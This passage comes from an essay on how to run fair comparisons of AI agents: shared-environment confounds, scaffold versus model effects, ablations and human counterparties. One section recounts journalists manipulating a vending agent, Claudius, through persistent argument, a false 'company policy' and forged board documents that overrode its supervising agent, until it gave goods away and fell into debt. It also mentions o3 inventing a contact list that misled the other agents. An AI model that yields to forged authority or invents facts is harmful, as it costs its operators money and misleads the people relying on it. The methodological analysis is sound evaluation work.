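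The gap could still have several other causes. A chess match needs two players, so each agent's total depends partly on how quickly its opponents move. The numbers also measure quantity, not quality. Each model has only one copy in the Village, and its memory carries over from one goal to the next. Sonnet's memory went back to the spring, while Opus had only recently joined.

An agent's history can hurt its later performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many supposed software errors in its memory that it started treating its own misclicks as bugs too. AI Village asks whether a new copy would develop the same habit. The team could find out by starting a fresh copy of an old model on the day a new model joins. If a fresh Sonnet also made about eight exhibits, the original Sonnet's long memory would probably not be the reason it made so few.

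Earlier comparisons are harder to interpret because models also joined at different times. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* calls Sonnet 3.7 "unambiguously our top performer" in the first 30 days, when the agents raised $1,984 for charity. But Sonnet was the only agent present the whole time. GPT-4.1 arrived on day 12, o3 on day 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23, by which time Sonnet had set up the first donation page and a Twitter account.

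The agents also divided the work. One took on Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot, and another made images for the campaign. Judging each agent by the money it raised would undervalue the one that made the images. A fairer comparison is between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5, which both tried to set up a donation page at the same time. Only Sonnet 3.7 succeeded, but this was a single task that each model attempted once.

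Agents in AI Village can harm or help each other's results. When o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, the others believed it, and every agent lost more than eight hours. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced which games they were doing well at, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. AI Village checked this by repeating the contest without the shared chat, and the agents then stayed with whichever game they had started on.

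It also gave some Village goals to single agents, which were typically about as effective as the whole group. This is a useful check on how much the group contributes, but to compare models, the team would have to run each one alone on the same goal several times.

The current room assignments create another confound. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the team usually puts the strongest model from each leading developer in one chat room and all the other agents in a second. This protects the strong models from distraction, but it also gives them stronger collaborators, which may be part of the reason if they do more work. The team could separate the effect of the model from that of its collaborators by assigning agents to rooms at random for a few weeks.

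Comparisons across the year are the weakest, because the agents' working hours and contact with people changed along with the goals and the web. In spring 2025 the agents worked two hours a day, and human visitors to the chat helped them, trolled them and sent them to watch cat videos. By the end of the year they worked four or five hours a day without visitors. The newer agents were probably better, since AI Village saw old failures disappear across several kinds of task. But these records can't show how much better, and AI Village calls them existence proofs rather than controlled measurements.

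Sharing a space matters less when the agents barely affect each other. In Alpha Arena, the trading accounts were too small to move one another's prices noticeably. *ASIWorld* put 14 models in one survival game, where they completed one trade and formed two teams, but neither team entered a dungeon together. The models could still have competed for materials or building sites, so the logs should record such competition too.

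### When an identical setup favours one model

*ASIWorld* gave every model the same instructions, tools and scaffold, but the scaffold was Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. Claude models took the first three places with scores of 48.7, 47.6 and 46.0, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 44.9.

The Claude models may be better at the game. They may also be more used to how Claude Code presents tools and reports errors. A small advantage from that familiarity could have decided third place, where the gap was only 1.1 points. The paper acknowledges that its scores reflect the model and scaffold together, and no model played in a different scaffold.

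A shared scaffold can unintentionally favour one model. Suppose the group developed its shop agent with the old model and added a reminder to the instructions whenever the agent made a mistake, such as failing to check the stock. After a month, the instructions contained thirty reminders, which cover the old model's typical mistakes but not the new one's. If the group now switches models and changes nothing else, the new model has to work with instructions written for the old one.

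A model's results can also depend on the tools it is given. AI Village retired Grok 4 because the model couldn't write commands in the format the scaffold required. That failure is very little evidence about whether Grok 4 could raise money for charity.

Some groups therefore make small exceptions. According to Binksmith, Gemini agents in the Village get two extra reminders, to look up an element's position before clicking on it and to make only one tool call at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works through text commands and has a special script for email. These changes make the setups less alike but probably make the comparison fairer, because they stop avoidable technical errors from deciding the result.

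The Village team also tested whether its scaffold was holding models back. For four months it ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference from the first. This suggests the Village scaffold wasn't holding Opus back much, though the team relied on general impressions. The test didn't include Gemini or GPT, which might gain more from a scaffold designed for them.

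Project Deal is less exposed to this problem because both of its models came from the same company. It could still have favoured Opus if the team wrote and tested its instructions mainly with that model. The report doesn't discuss whether the team did so.

Whether to adapt the instructions to each model depends on the claim. If the shop's owner wants to know whether to replace the old model tomorrow, the group should leave the instructions unchanged, since that is what the owner would do. If the claim is that one model is better at running shops, each model should get the same amount of preparation. One engineer could spend ten hours per model adapting the scaffold in a practice shop, then stop before the real comparison begins. The group should publish both versions of the instructions so readers can see whether one model received more help.

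## Separate the scaffold's effect from the model's

When an engineer rewrites the shop's instructions for the new model, the model and the scaffold change together, and either could explain a better result. Experimenters have three ways to separate their effects, and each measures something different.

With a locked scaffold, every model runs in the same scaffold. The group would run the old and the new model in its existing shop software and change nothing else. This shows which model earns more in that software, and it needs only one condition per model.

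A factorial grid, which tests every model in every scaffold, shows whether the better model stays better when the scaffold changes, and how much the scaffold affects each model's performance. Two models and two scaffolds need four conditions, while five of each need 25.

Ablating one part of the scaffold, such as the bookkeeping tool, shows what that part adds for one model with the rest of the scaffold in place.

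A locked scaffold can give a sound ranking of models even when the choice of scaffold greatly affects their scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small set of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Sonnet led by 22 points whichever scaffold was locked. A locked scaffold can mislead when it helps one model more than another.

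### Two models in two scaffolds

Suppose two models get these scores out of 100:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 |

An experimenter who tests only with scaffold 1 will report that B is better by 10 points, while one who tests only with scaffold 2 will report that A is better by 5. Each result is correct for the scaffold used.

Suppose a company moves from model A in scaffold 1 to model B in scaffold 2 and gains 15 points. The share of the gain it credits to the new model depends on whether it counts the model change or the scaffold change first.

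| Order of the changes | Scores along the way | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then scaffold | 40, 50, 55 | +10 | +5 |
| Scaffold, then model | 40, 60, 55 | −5 | +20 |
| Average of both orders | | +2.5 | +12.5 |

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. The credits always add up to the total gain, and no factor benefits from coming first. Calculating the credits requires a score for every combination of factors, so the rule doesn't save any runs. For example, six factors can be added in 720 orders, and calculating their Shapley values requires scores for all 64 combinations.

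The average is useful for dividing up a gain but a poor guide to what to change next. In this example, switching models gains 10 points with scaffold 1 and loses 5 with scaffold 2, so nobody gains the average of 2.5. The best choice was to keep model A and change only the scaffold, which would have scored 60. Anyone who publishes a Shapley value should therefore publish the four scores next to it.

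If the company had only the 40 and the 55, it would know that it had gained 15 points but not why. Anthropic was in the same position after the two phases of Project Vend.

The interaction in this table is the scaffold's effect on B minus its effect on A, or 5 − 20 = −15. It combines four scores, so it is harder to measure precisely than the difference between two. If repeated runs of one combination have a standard deviation of 10 points, one run of each combination gives the interaction a standard error of 20 points. Reducing that to 5 would take 16 runs of each combination, or 64 in all.

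### Nine combinations on 100 coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues (not the team that ran the customer-service experiments) argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. To test this, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Every agent could take up to 50 steps per task.

The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the model's input, did not retry failed tools and never checked the work. The improved scaffold summarised and searched the history, showed the model fewer tools and retried failures. The full scaffold also checked the work after each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

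| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Gap between best and worst model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's scores across the scaffolds, which averaged 18.48 for the three models. The variance across models within each scaffold averaged 2.37, so scaffold variance was 7.8 times model variance.

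This ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose the models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which kept model variance small. They deliberately made the minimal scaffold bare, which made scaffold variance large. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. If they had added a weak fourth model that solved 30% of the tasks in every scaffold, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues say they don't expect 7.8 to hold everywhere, and they restrict their argument to models of similar ability.

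They also counted ranking reversals, in which one model beats another in one scaffold and loses to it in a different one. They found six in nine comparisons, which is weak evidence of interaction between model and scaffold. Six is the highest possible count, because with three scaffolds each pair of models can have either no reversals or two. But if the three models were equally good in every scaffold, chance alone would still produce six reversals in about 47% of such experiments. Two of the six also depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold.

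Whether the gaps between models are real depends on the kind of chance we consider. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task, so a gap of 2.5 points looks larger than the run-to-run noise on these 100 tasks. The runs agree surprisingly closely, because *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found standard deviations above 1.5 points on the full 500 tasks of the same benchmark, which would suggest more than 3 points on 100. The paper that reports the grid puts its cost at about $216, so more runs would have been affordable.

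The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Gaps of 2.5 to 5 points could easily disappear on a different set of 100 tasks.

The evidence for the full scaffold's gains is stronger, because all three models improved by at least 8 points in both runs. In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold ran out of steps or lost track of what they had found, while the full scaffold's checks caught repairs that broke something else. These differences may explain the gains. The experiment doesn't show which added features mattered, because each scaffold changed several at once.

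### Why other experiments credit the model

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) varies both factors more widely, running five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds that people actually use, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw. Each combination attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

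*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found almost no scaffold effect in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. In a statistical model predicting whether an agent would succeed, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the agent's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. The paper estimates reasoning ability from separate test questions and treats it as a property of the language model.

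The table shows these results alongside the coding grid. The shares in its first row come from applying the *MedicalHarness* formula to each coding run's scores.

| Experiment | Models | Scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen to be close | 3, from stripped to full | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% between runs |
| Wang and colleagues | 5, of different strengths | 5 existing products | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% between runs |
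| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3, far apart | 2, fairly similar | 41.4%, as reasoning ability | 1.5% | Not separate | 30.1% from the domain and scope of the task, plus smaller terms |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which differ greatly from one another. Their two scaffolds were similar, since both were simple loops in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and continues. An experiment that varies the model much more than the scaffold will tend to find a large effect from the model and little from the scaffold.

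*MedicalHarness* shows the same sensitivity within a single experiment, where excluding two models changed whether the scaffold or the model mattered more. On questions about long patient histories, scaffold variance was 0.64 times model variance across all five models, but 1.45 times model variance across the three models in the paper's main results.

The percentages are also shares of different totals. Ríos-García and colleagues include variation between easy and hard tasks, which Wang and colleagues average out first. Wang and colleagues' figure of about a quarter for the scaffold also includes the interaction between scaffold and model. They could equally have added the interaction to the model's share, which would then have been 70%.

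An experimenter should therefore report effects in points or dollars before reporting shares. A share such as "the scaffold explains 87% of the variance" depends on which other models were in the experiment, whereas "the full scaffold solved 13 more tasks in 100 with GLM-5.1" means the same thing regardless of them.

These results also make the general claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* hard to test. Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment would contradict the claim if it found more model variance than scaffold variance on long tasks among comparable models. In *MedicalHarness*, model variance was larger in all four groups of tasks when all five models were included. A defender could reply that those five models weren't comparable, and could say the same after every unfavourable result unless "comparable" is defined in advance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition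 is informal.

Ríos-García and colleagues overreach in the other direction when they conclude, on the thin evidence of two similar loops, that scaffold engineering alone can't repair their agents' poor reasoning. In a better test, they gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps improved results on some routine workflows, but on problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This makes it less likely that a little extra guidance would help, but giving agents steps is different from using a scaffold that forces them to test each hypothesis.

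### The interaction inside *MedicalHarness*

On hospital browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 26% of attempts with the Claude Code scaffold and 0% with Codex. Qwen3.6 succeeded in 47% with Claude Code and 42% with Codex, so a team that tested only Qwen3.6 would think the two scaffolds were nearly interchangeable.

OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-OSS-120B, so this result is also a reason not to assume that a company's scaffold suits all its models. GPT-OSS-120B used about 0.1 million tokens per attempt in Codex and 4.1 million in Claude Code, which suggests that it usually stopped too early in Codex.

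The scaffolds often differed more in whether the agent answered than in how good its answers were. For eight of ten combinations of model and task group, scores on the questions that every scaffold had answered differed by 0.02 to 0.06 across scaffolds. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. In one scaffold, Qwen reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A longer limit might have removed much of that scaffold's disadvantage.

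The group running the shop should look for similar failures before concluding that one scaffold leads to better judgement. If an agent in scaffold 1 earns less because its software stops every Friday evening, the useful finding is about the stopping rule.

### Commercial scaffolds and plain ones

Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of hard coding tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. These figures come from a public leaderboard, where different teams may have used different settings and budgets, so the gap of nearly 10 points may not be due to Claude Code alone.

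METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison and finds no such advantage. METR normally tests models in its own scaffolds: ReAct, a plain loop, and Triframe, which has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best. For this comparison, METR tested Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better.

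| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial one came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For Opus the result is almost exactly a coin toss, and for GPT-5 it leans towards METR's own scaffold.

METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether too small a budget had held it back, and the result barely changed. Other disadvantages may remain, since METR describes its adaptations of the commercial scaffolds as rough. Codex also suits interactive use, and GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

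Scaffolds can still matter. METR's preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which would be an interaction between model and scaffold. If METR had tested both models in the same one of these scaffolds, it might have put one model at a disadvantage. METR's results fit well with those of Zhang and colleagues if a scaffold needs a few basic features, such as usable memory and error recovery, and further refinement adds less.

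### GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent gap between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

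| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each scaffold's best score, and they come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, the scaffold's effect ranges from about 36 to 80 points. Effort matters greatly in the Standard scaffold but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are already near 100%, so a setting that would help on harder games can't raise them much. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, so a larger budget doesn't explain its lead.

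TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so this comparison changed both factors:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No score on these games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

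We can make a rough guess at the missing score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on a public set of games when OpenAI turned on the same two features. If Sol also scored 38.3% here, the total gain of 92.1 points would divide as follows:

| Order of the changes | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 54.9 | 37.2 |
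| Scaffold first | 61.6 | 30.5 |

The model would account for more than half the difference in either order. In the Standard scaffold, Sol scored lower on these games than on the public set, so its missing score may well be below 38.3%, which would increase the model's share. TNW is right that the comparison was unfair, but its headline overstates the scaffold's effect.

OpenAI's test also turned on both features together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI says that preserving the reasoning stopped Sol from working out the game again at every move, and that summaries kept it from losing its early discoveries. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI gives no score for either feature alone. Two more runs, each with only one feature on, would have covered every combination.

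OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which scaffold was fair. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings its customers get, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using one approach without company-specific settings keeps the comparison between models fair. The Standard scaffold treats every model alike, but it withholds their earlier reasoning, which some models rely on more than others.

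ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result and label them, but the scores sometimes appear without the labels. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that entries may use either scaffold, while its *Results* lists GPT-6's 99.95% and Grok 4.7's 10.05% in one column without identifying the scaffold used for each. A reader can't tell how much of that gap is due to the models.

### Remove one part from a long run

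Comparing whole scaffolds in a grid doesn't show which part to keep. To find that out, the group has to remove one part of the shop's scaffold and run it again, which involves more than deleting a few lines of code when a run lasts several weeks.

The group should start with a part that the agent actually uses. They can check the existing logs to see whether the agent opened the bookkeeping tool 300 times or three. Wang and colleagues found that the feature that summarises old messages ran in only 2 to 5% of attempts at normal settings, so removing it there could hardly have changed the average. To test the feature, they built a small scaffold of their own and limited how much text the model could receive. Without summaries, Qwen's success rate on the browser tasks then fell from 44% to 5%, because 67 of 72 attempts reached the limit. Summaries are therefore vital under a tight limit, but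 this test doesn't show that they matter much in ordinary use.

An ablation has to remove everything that belongs to the component being tested. When Wang and colleagues removed planning, they took out the planning tool, its instructions, the reminders and the displayed plan. If researchers removed the accounting tool from an agent running a shop but still told it to update its accounts every evening, the agent might waste time looking for the tool, and they would be measuring the effect of bad instructions.

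The next step is to keep the budget and the information equal. Removing a second agent that reviews every order also saves money, so the group should decide whether the main agent can spend that money on checking its own orders. If it can, the comparison shows whether a reviewer is the best use of the money; otherwise, it shows whether adding a reviewer to the current system helps at all.

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen compared real plans with an equal amount of shuffled policy text, and the real plans scored about 7 points higher. Agents given the shuffled text scored 1.89 points higher than agents given no added text, so there was no sign that meaningless text had harmed the agents and exaggerated the benefit of real plans. The benefit came mostly from complex tasks. DeepSeek Flash and Qwen gained the most, while Kimi gained almost nothing.

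A matching control for the shop's bookkeeping tool would give the agent the same sales figures in a plain list. If the agent did equally well with the list, the benefit would come from the figures, and the group could drop the tool.

Other parts of the scaffold may also take over the work of the missing one. An agent without a bookkeeping tool might keep its accounts in its notes. With invented profits:

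| | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| With bookkeeping | $600 | $580 |
| Without bookkeeping | $570 | $250 |

Removing the bookkeeping lowers the agent's result by $30 and removing the notes lowers it by $20, so both parts look unimportant. Removing both lowers it by $350, because the agent needs somewhere to keep its accounts and can use either one. The group can catch this by checking the logs for signs that the agent used one part in place of the other, and by removing together any two parts that could replace each other. It should also report which configuration it started from, because adding bookkeeping to an agent with neither tool would raise the result by $330, while removing it from the complete scaffold lowers the result by only $30.

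The choice of outcome measure can also hide a component's effect. Zhang, Xu and Chen tested a verifier that read up to the last eight messages of a simulated customer-service conversation and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. Because it ran after the agent had finished, it couldn't raise the success rate, and an ablation that measured only success would have shown no benefit. But it cut the rate at which the system accepted wrong results from 57% to 21%.

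Whether the verifier or the plan is worth more therefore depends on what a mistake costs. Zhang, Xu and Chen express the value of a part as

value = V × (added successes) + L × (wrong acceptances avoided) − added cost

where V is the worth of a success and L the loss from accepting a wrong result. With a low L, the plans were worth more, and with a high L the verifier was. There is a catch for live experiments. A rejection at the end doesn't reverse a refund that the agent has already paid, so a shop would need a verifier that runs before the money leaves the account.

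Finally, the group has to repeat the comparison, because *CausalOdyssey* found apparent effects from parts that couldn't have had any. Repeated live runs are expensive, so it makes sense to compare many short runs in a simulated shop first and test only the most promising part in the lobby. The group should record more than the profit from each run, because one measure can miss a part's effect. When Wang and colleagues removed planning, Qwen's average score on clinical calculations fell by only 0.02, but the number of attempts without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

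### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Long video games make these problems easy to see because every player faces the same world. In 2025, viewers could watch Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red and Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. Only Gemini finished, and many viewers attributed the difference to the models.

Their scaffolds differed. An independent developer built Gemini's, which gave it a text map of the areas it had explored and helper agents for planning routes and solving puzzles. Claude worked with annotated screenshots, a navigation tool and its own notes. In the two-by-two table, viewers saw Claude in scaffold 1 and Gemini in scaffold 2. Gemini may have been the better player, but a map helps a lot in a game that is largely about finding the way through caves and buildings.

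Pokémon would be much easier to test properly than a shop, because an emulator can save the game and restore it exactly. An experimenter could take ten saved positions, such as the entrance to a difficult cave, and run both models from each position in both scaffolds. Day-long runs would show which combinations of model and scaffold get through the cave, without the need to play the whole game four times. The full game would still be necessary to see how an agent copes with the consequences of its own early mistakes.

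Later runs used simpler scaffolds. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the original, with a scaffold that provided only images. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5 finished it with a "minimal, vision-only harness". If these scaffolds gave less help than the ones from 2025, the change should have made the newer models look worse, so it can't easily explain why they did better.

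This is fairly good but incomplete evidence that the models improved. FireRed is a newer version of the game, and the newer models may have learned from what people wrote about the earlier runs. "Vision-only" describes what the model can see of the game, not how the scaffold handles memory or what happens when the agent gets stuck. The runs are even weaker evidence of whether Sol or Fable is the better player, since each had its own scaffold.

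### Does it make sense to separate them?

One might object that separating the model's effect from the scaffold's is artificial, because customers use the two together. The shop's owner receives a single profit that both helped produce, and there may be no meaningful way to divide it between them.

Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes products but reply that people also use the scores to rank models. Someone who reads that model B is better may use it in a different scaffold, where the result might not hold. A ranking of models therefore needs either a locked scaffold or a grid, and in both cases a full description of the scaffold.

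The reply is convincing when people choose the model and the scaffold separately. An owner who only wants to replace the model can compare models on a locked scaffold. A developer deciding whether to spend the next month on a better memory or wait for a better model needs at least a small grid of models and scaffolds. A customer choosing between two finished products needs neither and can compare them as sold, which takes less work and answers the question, provided that nobody presents the result as a ranking of models.

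The objection is strongest when the interaction is large, as in the two-by-two example, because a model then has no score independent of the scaffold. An experimenter can still say which model is better in each scaffold.

The border between scaffold and model is also moving. ARC Prize's test counts preserved reasoning as part of the scaffold, but OpenAI trains its models to use it and provides it through the same service as the model. Removing it could put all models on a fair footing, or it could unfairly handicap the models trained to use it. The experimenter has to choose, and a reader who knows which features were on can judge whether the result applies to the system they plan to use.

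## Vary the human counterparties and the environment

Trying new models and scaffolds in the same lobby can't show whether the shop's $600 depended on easy-going customers or a closed canteen. The group has to keep the agent the same and change the people or the surroundings to find out.

Experimenters can control for the people in five main ways. Most make the shop less like an ordinary one, and all raise a question of consent or disclosure.

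| Control | What it can show | Cost in realism | Consent or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same agent to different groups | Whether the result depends on the crowd | Invited groups may treat the shop as a game | A notice that the shop is an experiment |
| Assign customers to conditions at random | Whether the condition matters, whoever the customers are | Customers can't choose how they shop | Agreement to random assignment |
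| Give some customers a script | Whether two agents respond differently to the same pressure | Actors don't improvise or spend their own money | Informed actors, and an explanation to any supplier whose time a script wastes |
| Hide which agent or operator is answering | Whether expectations change how people behave | Customers usually know whom they are dealing with | Agreement to withheld information, and an explanation afterwards |
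| Record who the customers are | Whether two crowds were alike | People who give their names may behave better | Permission to collect and keep personal data |

Scripted requests are quick to set up. Three colleagues could ask for a discount in the same words on the same day of every run, then claim a refund for a missing drink. If one agent gives in and another refuses, the wording of the request can't be the reason. But a determined customer keeps trying after a script would have ended, so an agent that passes the scripted test may still be easy to fool.

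Hiding the agent's identity can be easy, as in Project Deal, where participants rated the results before they learned how the markets differed. The shop could post a notice that several versions of the agent take turns, without revealing which one is running. Hiding whether a person or a machine is answering is a more serious deception, and the law may require disclosure when it is a machine.

Records of who the customers are can help explain large differences in an agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had different groups of people use the same customer-service agent. It completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. If 80% of one shop's customers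 came from the first group and 80% of another's from the second, with the rest from the other group, the same agent's success rate would be about 7 percentage points higher in the first shop.

Seshadri and colleagues described the procedure to their participants beforehand, let them leave without penalty and paid everyone the same regardless of country. An experiment in a lobby is harder to run this way because passers-by and wholesalers haven't agreed to take part.

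People who work for an agent need more protection than people who buy a drink from it. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a San Francisco shop, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. This arrangement seems right, but it means the experiment can't show whether the agent would keep its staff if their wages depended on the agent.

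### The shopkeeper in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

After its own staff began to tire of testing Claudius, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases of Project Vend. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first refused outrageous requests. It told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

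Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. After 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius to give everything away for two hours. A colleague convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices fell to zero. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, stopped the giveaway, but Long produced forged documents showing that "the board" had suspended Seymour's powers, and everything was free again. The test ended after three weeks with Claudius about $1,000 in debt.

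The crowd was not the only thing that changed:

| | Anthropic's offices | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Phase one, then phase two | Both, according to Anthropic |
| Main instruction | Make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers | Almost the same words |
| Customers | Staff of an AI company, for months | Journalists new to the shop |
| Purchases | A person approved each one | A person approved each one, then Claudius could spend up to $80 alone |
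| Time | About a month, then many more | Three weeks |
| Customers' aims | Buying things and playing tricks | Testing the agent for an article |

The $80 allowance removed a safeguard, so that change, rather than the journalists, could have caused some of the debt. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, which suggests somebody either approved the order or let it through to see what would happen.

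The number of people may have mattered as much as their profession. If each person has an independent 2% chance of finding a working trick, a group of seven has a 13% chance of finding at least one, and a group of 70 has a 76% chance. One successful trick was enough to make the whole shop free, so a shop like this can lose money because of its most persistent customer even when the other 69 are honest.

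The newsroom test shows that forged documents and patient argument can defeat Claudius and its CEO, and one case is enough to refute a claim that the phase-two setup withstands determined people. The test is much weaker evidence that journalists are harder for the agent to handle than Anthropic's staff, who also got plenty of free goods in their first month. A fairer comparison would use the first three weeks in both places, with the same setup and spending limit.

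The test also can't show which setup did better in the newsroom, because Wilkins reports only one debt figure for the three weeks. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret if the reporters tried the setups one after the other, since they would have had practice by the time they used the second.

### Two setups and two crowds

A small factorial grid could separate the setup from the crowd. With invented profits for three weeks in each condition:

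| | Office staff | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-one setup | −$400 | −$1,000 |
| Phase-two setup | +$300 | −$900 |

The phase-two setup improves the result by $700 with the office staff but by only $100 with the journalists. This would support Anthropic's reading of phase two, that Claudius got a lot better at good-faith business but remained an easy target for adversarial testers. Testing that reading takes all four results, because it describes an interaction between setup and crowd. If the phase-two setup had lost only $300 with the journalists, it would have helped by $700 with both crowds, and Anthropic's reading would be wrong.

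Both crowds should have the same spending limit, the same number of people in the channel and no earlier experience with the agent. The order of the setups also matters, so half of each crowd could use a machine that starts with the phase-one setup while the other half uses one that starts with the phase-two setup. The two halves would need separate channels, though they could still share tricks in person. With two machines in each place, the design would take six weeks.

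It would still not explain why journalists make a difference, because the experimenters can't randomly assign people to be journalists. They can, however, randomly assign aims. Half the people in each building could receive $20 to spend as they like, and the other half a bonus for every free item they obtain, with each half using its own machine. If the journalists did no more damage than office staff with the same bonus, the newsroom result would be due more to people's aims than to who they were. Paying people to attack the shop would make the experiment less realistic, and everyone should know beforehand that the stock is there for a test.

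### Simulated customers

A simulated customer is a language model instructed to play a customer. The group can start every run with the same customer, shopping list and opening message, and test twenty agents overnight without asking anyone's permission. Later messages will differ, because the model's output is partly random and depends on what each agent writes. Companies also withdraw models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but found that it had been retired. The group could avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model.

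Two recent studies test whether simulated customers can replace human ones. Both use τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests such as returns or flight changes and a program checks the final state of the database.

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

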